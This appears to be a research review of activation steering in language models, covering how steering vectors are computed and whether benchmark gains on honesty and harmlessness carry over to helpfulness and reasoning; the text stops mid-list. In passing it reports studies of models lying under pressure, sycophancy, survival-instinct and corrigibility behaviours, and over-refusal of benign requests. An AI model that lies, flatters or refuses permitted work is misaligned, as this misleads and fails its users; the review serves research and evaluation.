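# Do activation steering gains on honesty and harmlessness benchmarks carry over to helpfulness, creativity and nuanced reasoning?

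## What activation steering is and what a benchmark gain is taken to show

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it, by altering some of the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and more or less ready to refuse requests. They usually judge the result by the change in a benchmark score. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025), for example, reports that steering raised the honesty score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, from 20.8 to 38.0. A model that lies less on a test may or may not be more helpful, more inventive or better at weighing a hard question, and it may be worse at all three. How much one can infer from the score depends on what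 steering does inside the model and on what the benchmark measures.

### The steering update

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a long list of numbers for each token and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steers four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each token's list.

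Steering relies on the idea that some behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space of numbers. To find such a direction, a researcher collects contrasting examples. In contrastive activation addition, the method that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, both members of a pair contain the same two-choice question. One ends with the answer letter that matches the behaviour, the other with the letter for its opposite. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at the answer letter, and averages the differences over N pairs:

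v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The topic and wording of each question appear on both sides of the subtraction, so they should largely cancel. The remaining vector v is the steering vector.

The mathematical reason for taking the average is that it minimizes expected squared error. If a single vector v is added to each negative activation h⁻ to bring it close to its positive partner h⁺, the expected squared error is E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². The derivative with respect to v is −2E[h⁺ − h⁻ − v], and setting it to zero gives v = E[h⁺ − h⁻], the mean difference. Im and Li (2025) prove this in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* and add that the vector is best on average but may suit individual examples badly. The theorem also concerns only distances between activations, so it implies nothing directly about the quality of the generated text.

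With v in hand, the researcher picks a layer and changes the activations there as the model generates its answer:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

In a toy model with three numbers per token, if the positive examples have mean activation (2, 1, 0) and the negative ones (0, 1, 1), the steering vector is the difference, v = (2, 0, −1). The middle number is the same in both means, so steering doesn't change it. With a strength of α = 0.5, steering adds (1, 0, −0.5) to a new activation h = (1, 0.5, −0.2), which becomes (2, 0.5, −0.7). The later layers then compute from the new values.

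In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, towards the topic of weddings. They built a vector from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about weddings and on a blank prompt, then added it to the model's activations as it generated text. At the best layer, this raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

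A researcher has to choose the layer, token positions and strength, which together make up the operating point, by trial. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, which steers selected components within layers, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) say they have no theoretical argument for the best strength. They suggest increasing it if untruthful answers are the main worry and reducing it if helpfulness matters too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used a more explicit rule, choosing the setting that produced the most of the desired trait while the text kept at least 90% of its normal coherence score. They also tried steering only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

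*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) compares adding a direction with removing one. Removal, called directional ablation, scales the vector to length one, giving r, and subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it: h′ = h − r(rᵀh). In the toy example, the part of h along v is (0.88, 0, −0.44), so ablation leaves (0.12, 0.5, 0.24), which has no component along v. Steering with a negative α is cruder because it subtracts a fixed amount, however much was there. With α = −0.5, the same activation becomes (0, 0.5, 0.3), which has a small component in the direction opposite to v.

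Two older ways of changing a model's behaviour are fine-tuning, which changes the weights (the parameters learned in training), and prompting, which changes the input text. Steering changes neither. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering should be considered a form of adaptation alongside the other two, and note that it is easy to undo, like prompting but unlike fine-tuning. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can steer only models with openly released weights.

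Steering can also be combined with the older methods. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on corrigibility, here meaning willingness to let developers change the model. The model's average probability for the corrigible answer was 0.57 by default, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for the behaviour, 0.83 with steering and 0.93 with both. Computing a steering vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the smaller 7B model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

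### What the usual tests measure

The best-known test of truthfulness in this literature is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. For example, when asked whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that it can help. In the main version of the test, the model writes an answer and a judge marks it. In the multiple-choice version, the model writes nothing, and its score is the share of probability it gives to the true reference answers.

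An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also score whether answers are informative. Their best model answered 58% of questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively.

Li and colleagues had reason to think steering would help on this test. In the 7B version of LLaMA, a model family from Meta, a simple classifier reading the model's activations could separate true from false answers far more accurately than the model could produce true ones, with a gap of about 40%. Evidently, the model contained some information that was not reaching its output. Their intervention raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

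TruthfulQA compares answers with the facts, so it measures accuracy, and a model can be accurate without being honest. MASK, the benchmark that Góral and colleagues used, was designed to separate accuracy from honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. A language model acting as judge extracts the claim from each answer. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts.

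One of their items concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%, was above 5%. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 4%, and says so even under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. A model is accurate but dishonest if it answers correctly when asked neutrally, then writes "below 5%" when the scenario rewards that answer. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). So a larger model's better score on a factual test is poor evidence that it is more honest.

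In MASK, Ren and colleagues record evasion separately and do not count it as lying. Their honesty score is one minus the proportion of lies, so an intervention that turned lies into evasions would raise it, just as one that turned lies into truthful statements would.

The usual test of harmlessness is a set of requests that a model should not fulfil. SORRY-Bench, by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), has 440 of them, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm. Whether an answer opens with an apology or with "Sure", it counts as a fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe request, and as a refusal if it doesn't, so a page of meaningless repetition counts as a refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses a stricter scheme, in which repetitive or unclear answers stay in the total but count neither as refusals nor as harmful compliance.

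Refusing is only one way to be harmless, and it can also be a failure. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 answered it in full when the wording was neutral and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. Yuan and colleagues instead train on the safety of the answer, rewarding the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. The best answer to a borderline request may then be a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous detail, which a count of outright refusals would not record as safe.

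The opposite error is to refuse a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench use prompts of this kind to measure it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused benign requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, Airavata refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% and complied with 0.16%. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model recognises harm or just refuses many requests.

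### Transfer and preservation

Transfer means that qualities the researcher did not steer for also improve, as when a model steered towards honesty writes better stories or gives more useful advice. Preservation means only that those qualities do not get worse. A steered model whose stories are exactly as good as before shows preservation but not transfer.

Showing that steering preserves a capability takes different evidence from showing that its gains transfer to that capability. Raj counts a capability as preserved only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stays within a fixed budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If accuracy falls by 1 point, with an interval from −2.5 to +0.5, the result passes with a 3-point budget and fails with a 1-point budget. A claim of transfer would need the whole interval to lie above zero. A small test that found no change,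 with an interval from −8 to +8, would support neither claim, and a result of "no significant difference" often means only that the test had too few questions.

*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark built for steering, makes a related distinction between effectiveness on the target behaviour and effects on other behaviours, which it calls "entanglement". Entanglement includes both gains and losses, so one still has to check which a given change was.

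### From a higher score to a better model

Papers on steering tend to move from a benchmark gain to a favourable verdict on the model in a few steps, as Panickssery and colleagues clearly do. They measured the effect of each steering vector on 50 held-out two-choice questions, then had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 10 how much free-form answers displayed the target behaviour. They also tested the steered models on ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem solving, and found no significant effect. They conclude in their abstract that the method "significantly alters model behavior" and "minimally reduces capabilities".

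Spelled out in full, the inference from a gain to "the model is better" has four premises:

1. The score moved because the named behaviour moved.
2. The behaviour also moves in open-ended generation.
3. Other valued behaviours did not get worse.
4. The checks used would have revealed it if they had.

The first premise is that the test measures the intended trait. A higher honesty score, for example, is taken to mean that the model has become more honest, rather than more evasive or more drawn to a particular answer label, a possibility that Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) raise in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. The second premise is that the gain carries over to ordinary use, where nobody supplies the answer options and the model has to write several paragraphs. The Llama 2 work uses GPT-4's ratings as evidence for this second premise.

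The third premise is that steering preserves everything users value that the researcher did not set out to change. Nobody can test all of that, so in practice the evidence is a short list of capability benchmarks. Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU. Herbster and colleagues used MMLU along with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges written answers. The fourth premise is that results on these benchmarks indicate whether steering harmed other capabilities. An unchanged MMLU score is evidence that steering did not harm a model's storytelling only if worse storytelling would tend to come with a lower MMLU score. Raj therefore asks researchers to state, in any claim about steering, both the behaviour it targets and the capabilities they checked.

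Together, the four premises support the conclusion that the model has gained something and lost nothing important. To support the further claim that the gain transfers, for example that steering for honesty also makes a model more helpful or more creative, one would have to measure helpfulness or creativity directly and find that it rose.

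## What a gain on a two-choice test measures

Researchers have tested the first two premises, that a gain reflects the named behaviour and that it carries over to free writing, and found that each fails for some vectors. Steering can push a model towards the letter that labels an answer rather than the answer's meaning. It can also change which answer a model picks while leaving its free writing largely unchanged.

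### Building and scoring a vector with answer letters

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses answer letters both to build the steering vector and to score it. In one refusal item used by Panickssery and colleagues, the question is how to plagiarise an essay without being caught by a plagiarism checker. Option A gives a tip about rewording sentences and option B declines to help, so the item contributes the activation at "B" minus the activation at "A" to the vector. The score is the average probability that the steered model assigns to the letter of the refusing answer, so the model never has to write a refusal.

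The two copies of each question differ only in the answer letter, which makes the comparison tight but means that the difference in activations can reflect the letter as well as the behaviour. Suppose that each pair's difference is b + sℓ, where b reflects the behaviour, ℓ is the difference between the activations for "A" and for "B", and s is +1 when the behaviour's answer is A and −1 when it is B. The vector is the average over pairs, which is b plus ℓ times the average of s. If the behaviour's answer is always A, the vector includes all of ℓ, but if it is A in half of the pairs, the letter terms cancel. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reuses five of the CAA datasets and reports that each has this balance.

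Balance doesn't guarantee that b is large. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the "A" copies always separated from the "B" copies. The copies that matched the behaviour didn't separate from those that didn't match it until about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, this separation appeared abruptly at layer 10 of 32.

### Giving the letters new meanings

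Gao and colleagues devised a test of whether a steering vector affects the model's choice through the answer letters or through their meanings. They build a vector while the letters have one set of meanings, freeze it, and then give the letters new meanings in the test questions. Their main dataset, NormBank, describes what someone does in a given setting and labels it taboo, normal or expected. For instance, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. While they built the vectors, A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Each vector is the average difference between the model's activations for situations with one label and for matched situations with another, taken just before the model answers.

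Suppose a vector built to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" is applied to a question about the engineer cooking on the boat. With the original letters, where A means taboo and C means expected, the vector should make C more likely relative to A, whether it encodes the idea of "expected" or only a preference for the letter C. If the letters are reassigned so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that encodes the meaning should raise A relative to B, but one that encodes the letter will still raise C relative to A, which pushes the model towards "normal".

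Suppose, for example, steering changes the log probabilities of A, B and C by −1, 0 and +2. The letter effect is the change for C minus the change for A, or 3. The meaning effect is the change for A minus the change for B, or −1. The model has moved away from the answer the vector was meant to favour, even though the letter effect is large.

Gao and colleagues measured both effects in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, for all six ways of assigning the three meanings. They subtracted the average effect of random vectors of the same length.

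| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

An effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target letter over the other by about 100. After the letters are reassigned, the letter effect stays between 3.00 and 4.13, while the meaning effect ranges from −0.97 to 2.18 and averages only about 0.3. A researcher who ran only the original test would have found a large, precisely measured gain and could not have known that little of it remains when the letters change.

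The letter effect remained the larger one on the 309 pairs that the unsteered models classified correctly under all six assignments, so confusion about the new letters doesn't explain the result. Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect depended more on the label's place in its sequence than on its row, so the answer's position on the page doesn't explain the result either. The effect was weaker with the new symbols.

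Much of the letter effect comes from a small part of the vector. Gao and colleagues isolated the component along directions that directly raise or lower the probabilities of the answer letters. It made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. When they instead recorded activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the question and options, the letter effect fell by 98%. The resulting vector also had little effect on meaning, so recording activations earlier does not solve the problem.

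The finding has exceptions. An intervention on selected attention heads, modelled on the method of Li and colleagues, gave the same pattern on NormBank in the three models where it worked. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was again larger on average, but in Qwen2.5-7B the meaning effect was larger. The meaning effect was also larger in Qwen on the NormBank test that varied rows and symbols, at 2.20 compared with 1.55 for the letter effect.

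On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average result was the opposite. The meaning effect was larger than the letter effect under all five reassignments. On a probability scale, the meaning effect ranged from 0.067 to 0.196 and the letter effect from −0.023 to 0.102.

The Social Chemistry test also used different layers, a different steering strength and less closely matched pairs, so the dataset may not explain the different result. One possible cause is how deep in the models the steering was applied. On NormBank, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect when Gao and colleagues steered halfway through the models, and the letter effect became larger only in later layers. In their main NormBank experiment they steered three-quarters of the way through, while in the Social Chemistry test they steered near the middle in three of the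 four models.

If depth matters, ordinary CAA should be less exposed to the problem, because Panickssery and colleagues steer Llama 2 7B at layer 13 of 32 and use balanced data. The evidence is consistent with this. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B in the test questions for the published hallucination and refusal vectors, the effects remained 0.94 to 1.10 times their original size, so the gain from these two vectors is not a preference for a letter.

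Balancing also helped on NormBank. Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six assignments, which reduced the letter effect relative to the meaning effect in every model. The gain with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the gain when the models answered in words ("taboo", "normal", "expected") rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Choosing the vector with the higher score on the original test would therefore have meant choosing the one that improved the worded answers less.

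### From picking an answer to writing one

A vector can raise a model's score on the letter test without changing what the model writes. Panickssery and colleagues' results include an example. The table gives their letter scores and GPT-4's ratings for seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, without steering and at a steering strength of 1.

| Behaviour | Probability of matching letter | Rating of written answers |
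|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.30 → 0.75 | 0.26 → 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.64 → 0.91 | 2.82 → 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.81 → 0.90 | 3.28 → 3.84 |
| Survival instinct | 0.34 → 0.62 | 4.75 → 5.66 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.75 → 0.73 | 1.65 → 4.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.74 → 0.89 | 4.62 → 4.62 |

Both measures rise for the first four behaviours. For immediate reward and sycophancy, only the written answers change in the intended direction, so a two-choice test can miss an effect as well as overstate one. Refusal matters most for safety claims. The model became much more likely to pick the refusing option, but GPT-4 rated its written answers as no more likely to refuse.

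Gao and colleagues repeated this comparison for three of the published vectors, with stronger checks on the scoring. They collected 918 written responses from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and used the median score from three language-model judges. Refusal steering raised the log-probability margin on the answer letters by 3.76 in the 13B model and 2.80 in the 7B model. In the written responses, the refusal score changed by +0.10 and −0.36 respectively on a 0–10 scale. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, even though the writing test used twice the steering strength. Hallucination rose on both measures on average, but the increase in written responses was clear only in the 13B model (+2.72, against +0.29 in the 7B). Sycophancy fell slightly on the answer letters but rose in the written responses.

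A faulty judge is an unlikely explanation. Two people scored 180 of the responses without knowing which model or steering strength had produced them, and a third settled the 17 cases where their scores were far apart. The final human scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the judges' median scores.

One reason for such gaps is that a two-choice score is relative. It can rise because the matching answer became more likely or because the other one became less likely, and a model writing freely could say many other things. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) measured the two changes separately. They had GPT-4 write a matching and a non-matching continuation for each of 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, then recorded the probability Llama 2 7B Chat assigned to each continuation with and without steering.

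Steering for immediate reward made both matching and non-matching texts less likely. The corrigibility vector also failed to make matching texts more likely. The truthfulness intervention of Li and colleagues did better, making truthful texts more likely and false ones less likely by about the same amount. The method is limited because it measures the likelihood Llama assigns to text written by GPT-4, which may differ from anything Llama would write.

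Pres and colleagues also asked a model steered towards corrigibility, with and without two listed options, whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. With the options, it chose "Yes, I authorize this change". Without them, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. But Panickssery and colleagues print a response to the same question, also without options, in which their steered model authorises the change. The averages over many prompts are better evidence than these single examples.

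Pres and colleagues propose that an evaluation should use open-ended generation, take account of how confident the model is in its words, allow comparison across behaviours, and compare the steered model with a baseline. The second requirement favours measuring probabilities. In one of their examples, a model steered towards immediate reward still wrote that it would prefer the "latter" option, to wait for a better car. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have gone the other way. A two-choice test measures such probabilities directly, while a judge who sees one finished answer can miss the shift and conclude that steering failed.

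Two-choice tests are also easy to score from the next-token probabilities, and everyone who runs the test gets the same score. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) relies mainly on written answers scored by a language model, but adds a two-choice version of TruthfulQA to check that its conclusions don't depend on a biased judge. There is also some reason to expect the activation at an answer letter to encode more than the letter itself. Panickssery and colleagues found that once Llama 2 has given an answer letter, it typically goes on to justify that answer, as if committed to the behaviour. Raj likewise finds that sycophancy steering carries over cleanly to written answers, though refusal and hallucination steering do not.

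Two-choice tests are useful for screening steering vectors with little effort. They are poor evidence of how a vector affects written answers unless someone has also tested that vector on written answers, because the two kinds of results have so far agreed in some cases, differed in others, and sometimes pointed in opposite directions.

### Inputs that steer backwards

An average gain can hide the questions on which steering backfires. If steering raises the score by 3 on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average gain is still 1. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (July 2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues checked for this in two models on 40 two-choice datasets. For each question, they measured how far the model's raw score for the answer matching the behaviour exceeded its score for the other answer, and plotted this difference against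 steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They called the slope of the fitted line the steerability. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so steering towards the behaviour made the model less likely to choose the matching answer.

Answer labels explained a good part of this variation in some datasets. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so the letter difference should have dropped out of the average vector, but the models were still easier to steer when the answer matching the behaviour had a particular label. That label was B for the corrigibility data and A for another dataset, and it tended to be "Yes" in yes-or-no questions. Balancing the training data therefore doesn't make the model respond equally to the vector whichever letter is correct.

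Later work found warning signs that a researcher can compute before steering anything. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 two-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable where the individual training differences pointed in similar directions, and where positive and negative examples lay further apart along the steering vector relative to their spread. The usual measure of this separation, d′, takes each activation's position along the vector:

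d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½(variance of positives + variance of negatives))

If the two means lie at +1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.4, d′ is 5. With a standard deviation of 1, the groups overlap much more and d′ is 2. In Braun's interpretation, steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

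Hundia and colleagues tested the usefulness of d′ on five behaviours and three newer models. On two-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83% of the gain available at the best layer. It did about as well in open-ended generation (89%) when they built the vectors by averaging activations over written responses. Choosing a layer by d′ therefore seems to carry over to open-ended generation, but these results don't show that a vector built from answer letters would.

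For the three two-choice datasets with high d′, the output's position along the vector predicted almost perfectly whether steering had worked on an individual question. It was close to useless as a predictor for sycophancy and survival instinct, where d′ was about 2, and inconsistent throughout in open-ended generation. Hundia and colleagues suggest that earlier findings may look orderly partly because multiple-choice questions are simple.

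### Behaviours that resist steering

Most of these datasets concern a few dispositions of AI assistants, so Bas and Novak (2025) tested a wider range in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in open-ended answers, and GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each trait showed, from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower than prompting for characters such as a pirate or a vegan advocate (67.1 against 88.7), and lower still for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1).

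Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply the facts and vocabulary needed to play a specific person. This is plausible, but they steered every behaviour at layer 15, and some of the weaker categories might do better at other layers. Across the 50 behaviours, they also found no relation between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples (correlation −0.045). Braun measured separation relative to the spread of the examples, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

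Success in steering one kind of behaviour is weak evidence about another. Stronger steering didn't help with the difficult behaviours, because trait scores typically rose at first and then fell as the strength increased. Many steered answers displayed the trait but strayed from the question. Across all trials, relevance to the user's question averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88.

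## What current steering evaluations cover and omit

Bas and Novak found those losses of relevance and coherence because they scored both. Many earlier papers did not. In 2024, several researchers who had tested steering vectors published a list of such gaps. They objected that most papers relied on multiple-choice questions and tested each new method on its own dataset, which made methods hard to compare. Many papers also skipped checks for damage or ran checks that understated it. The researchers asked for shared benchmarks, routine capability tests, comparisons with fine-tuning, and realistic settings such as open-ended questions, multi-turn conversations and agents.

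Several benchmarks now test steering on more than honesty and harmlessness. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on written answers for 500 concepts. *SteeringSafety* tracks nine areas, from refusal to reasoning, across 18 datasets. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixes one operating point per method and tests whether it controls the behaviour, preserves capabilities and withstands changes to the prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, which covers personality, sentiment and features of language. The broadest benchmark is SteerScope, released in October with *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

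The table shows what each benchmark measures in six areas that matter for transfer and preservation.

| Benchmark | Helpfulness | Creativity | Diversity | Multi-step reasoning | Moral judgement | Multi-turn use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Relevance to the instruction | No | No | No | No | No |
| *SteeringSafety* | No | No | No | Final answers to expert, simple and long-document questions | Short moral dilemmas, political opinions | No |
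| FaithSteer-BENCH | No | No | No | Only within multiple-choice tests such as MMLU | No | No |
| SteerEval | Instruction following | No | No | Style of reasoning, not correctness | No | No |
| SteerScope | Relevance, instruction following, false refusals | No | No | Easiest level of a mathematics test | No | No |

Steering evaluations no longer test only safety. AxBench and SteerEval contain no safety tests, and SteerScope combines them with tests of knowledge, mathematics and language. But none of the five benchmarks scores creativity, measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary, or continues a conversation past the first answer. Xu and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue to future work, so the 2024 request to test it is still open. Only *SteeringSafety* tests moral judgement, using short dilemmas with labelled correct answers, so a model gets no credit for weighing the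 considerations well.

### How AxBench scores a written answer

Wu and colleagues steered two of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, towards each concept while they answered ordinary instructions. An LLM judge then gave each answer, of at most 128 tokens, three marks of 0, 1 or 2. The marks are for how clearly the concept appears (C), how relevant the answer is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

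score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Marks of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little below their ordinary average of 1.67. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so marks of 2, 0 and 2 give 0 even though their average is 1.33. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat the concept and ignore the question.

Full marks don't require a good answer, however. Under its instructions, the judge marks relevance only on whether the answer is on topic, regardless of coherence or informativeness, and marks fluency without considering informativeness or completeness. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and a user asks for a birthday present for a father who likes travel. "A framed photo of the Golden Gate Bridge would make a nice gift" could earn 2 on all three marks, for a perfect score of 2. The score would not fall if steering had left the model unable to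 think of anything more interesting, or if an on-topic answer contained a factual error.

The judge is also imprecise, though apparently no worse than a person. Yang and colleagues describe a check in which five people each marked 30 steered answers. Their marks correlated at 0.57 with each other's and at 0.58 with the judge's. Averaging over 500 concepts should largely remove random errors of this size, but not a consistent bias.

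Xu and colleagues use a similar score, with marks from 0 to 4, and vary how specific the target is. At the broadest level, the model might have to express autonomy, and at the narrowest, it must include a particular expression, such as "self-authored". On broad personality targets in Gemma-2-9B, steering with a mean-difference vector raised the concept mark from 0.45 to 3.16, while a simple prompt raised it to 2.57. The mark for following the instruction fell from 3.86 to 3.28 with steering, but only to 3.83 with the prompt. The combined scores were close, at 3.10 for steering and 2.99 for prompting. On the narrowest personality targets, steering left the concept mark unchanged at 0.05, while the prompt raised it to 2.87.

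### Capability checks that miss losses

Checking for damage with a single capability benchmark, as Panickssery and colleagues did with MMLU, can be misleading. Ding and colleagues tested steered models on MMLU, RACE (reading comprehension), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GLUE (short language tasks). The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over eight target behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. The probe method takes its direction from a trained classifier, and the principal-component method uses the direction along which the contrasting examples vary most.

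| Llama 2 Chat model and method | RACE | MMLU | OpenBookQA | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, contrastive activation addition | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| 7B, probe | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| 7B, principal component | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |
| 13B, contrastive activation addition | −0.4 | +2.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| 13B, probe | −3.0 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| 13B, principal component | −4.1 | +0.4 | −4.0 | −3.1 |

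In the 13B model, the probe and principal-component methods slightly raised MMLU accuracy but lowered accuracy on the other three tests, so a researcher who ran only MMLU would have concluded that these methods did no harm. In the 7B model, running only GLUE would have been misleading, since it rose by 3.6 points while reading comprehension fell by 20. The fourth premise, that the checks would have revealed a loss, can therefore fail even when the loss is in another multiple-choice test. We have even less reason to expect MMLU to reveal a loss in storytelling or advice.

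Contrastive activation addition did better than the other methods, leaving all four scores nearly unchanged or slightly higher. This supports Panickssery and colleagues' conclusion that it does little damage to such skills. The other methods' larger losses may be partly due to how Ding and colleagues set the steering strength. They chose the strength that maximised control of the target behaviour, with no limit on capability loss, so a weaker setting might have reduced those losses.

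FaithSteer-BENCH turns these measurements into three pass-or-fail gates. The first requires, among other things, that steering raise the average probability of the target answer by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70. The second allows an average capability loss of at most 2 points. The third requires the steered model to keep at least 80% of its target-answer probability under the worst of several changes to the prompt. For refusal, Ding and colleagues report results for contrastive activation addition and the probe method in four models, and none of the eight combinations passed all three gates. Contrastive activation addition passed the capability gate in every model, while the probe method failed it in every model.

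All eight combinations failed the demanding first gate. In Llama 2 7B Chat, contrastive activation addition raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.65 to 0.77, but the gate required a gain of 0.15. The robustness results are hard to interpret. The most damaging change was encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. This left the probability of the target answer between 0.46 and 0.51 in every case. A model that could not read the question would score about the same on a two-choice test, so the result may reflect trouble decoding Base64 more than fragile steering.

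Most of these benchmarks do little to test reasoning. SteerEval has an additional set of targets called "reasoning patterns", one of which is deductive reasoning. A sample question asks how the model decides whether a move in a board game is allowed when the rules are ambiguous. In the reference answer that matches the target, the model describes deducing what follows from the stated rules, while in the other it describes relying on intuition. A model can therefore score well by describing careful deduction without doing any. SteerScope checks answers to mathematics problems, but takes them only from the easiest level of the MATH dataset. SteeringSafety includes much harder questions, but both benchmarks mark only the final answer.

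### Steering compared with prompting

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models as Wu and colleagues. Of the 19 that steer activations, eight take a direction from averages or existing features without training on the task, nine learn their intervention from examples, and two use a separate network to produce an intervention from a description of the target. The other four are two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning.

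SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is AxBench's mark for how clearly the concept appears. Three describe the method: how well its effect carries over to other languages, how few training examples it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples it gets. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

- relevance and fluency, as in AxBench
- accuracy on MMLU, MATH, SuperGLUE (language understanding) and a two-choice version of TruthfulQA
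- success on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones
- two measures of social bias

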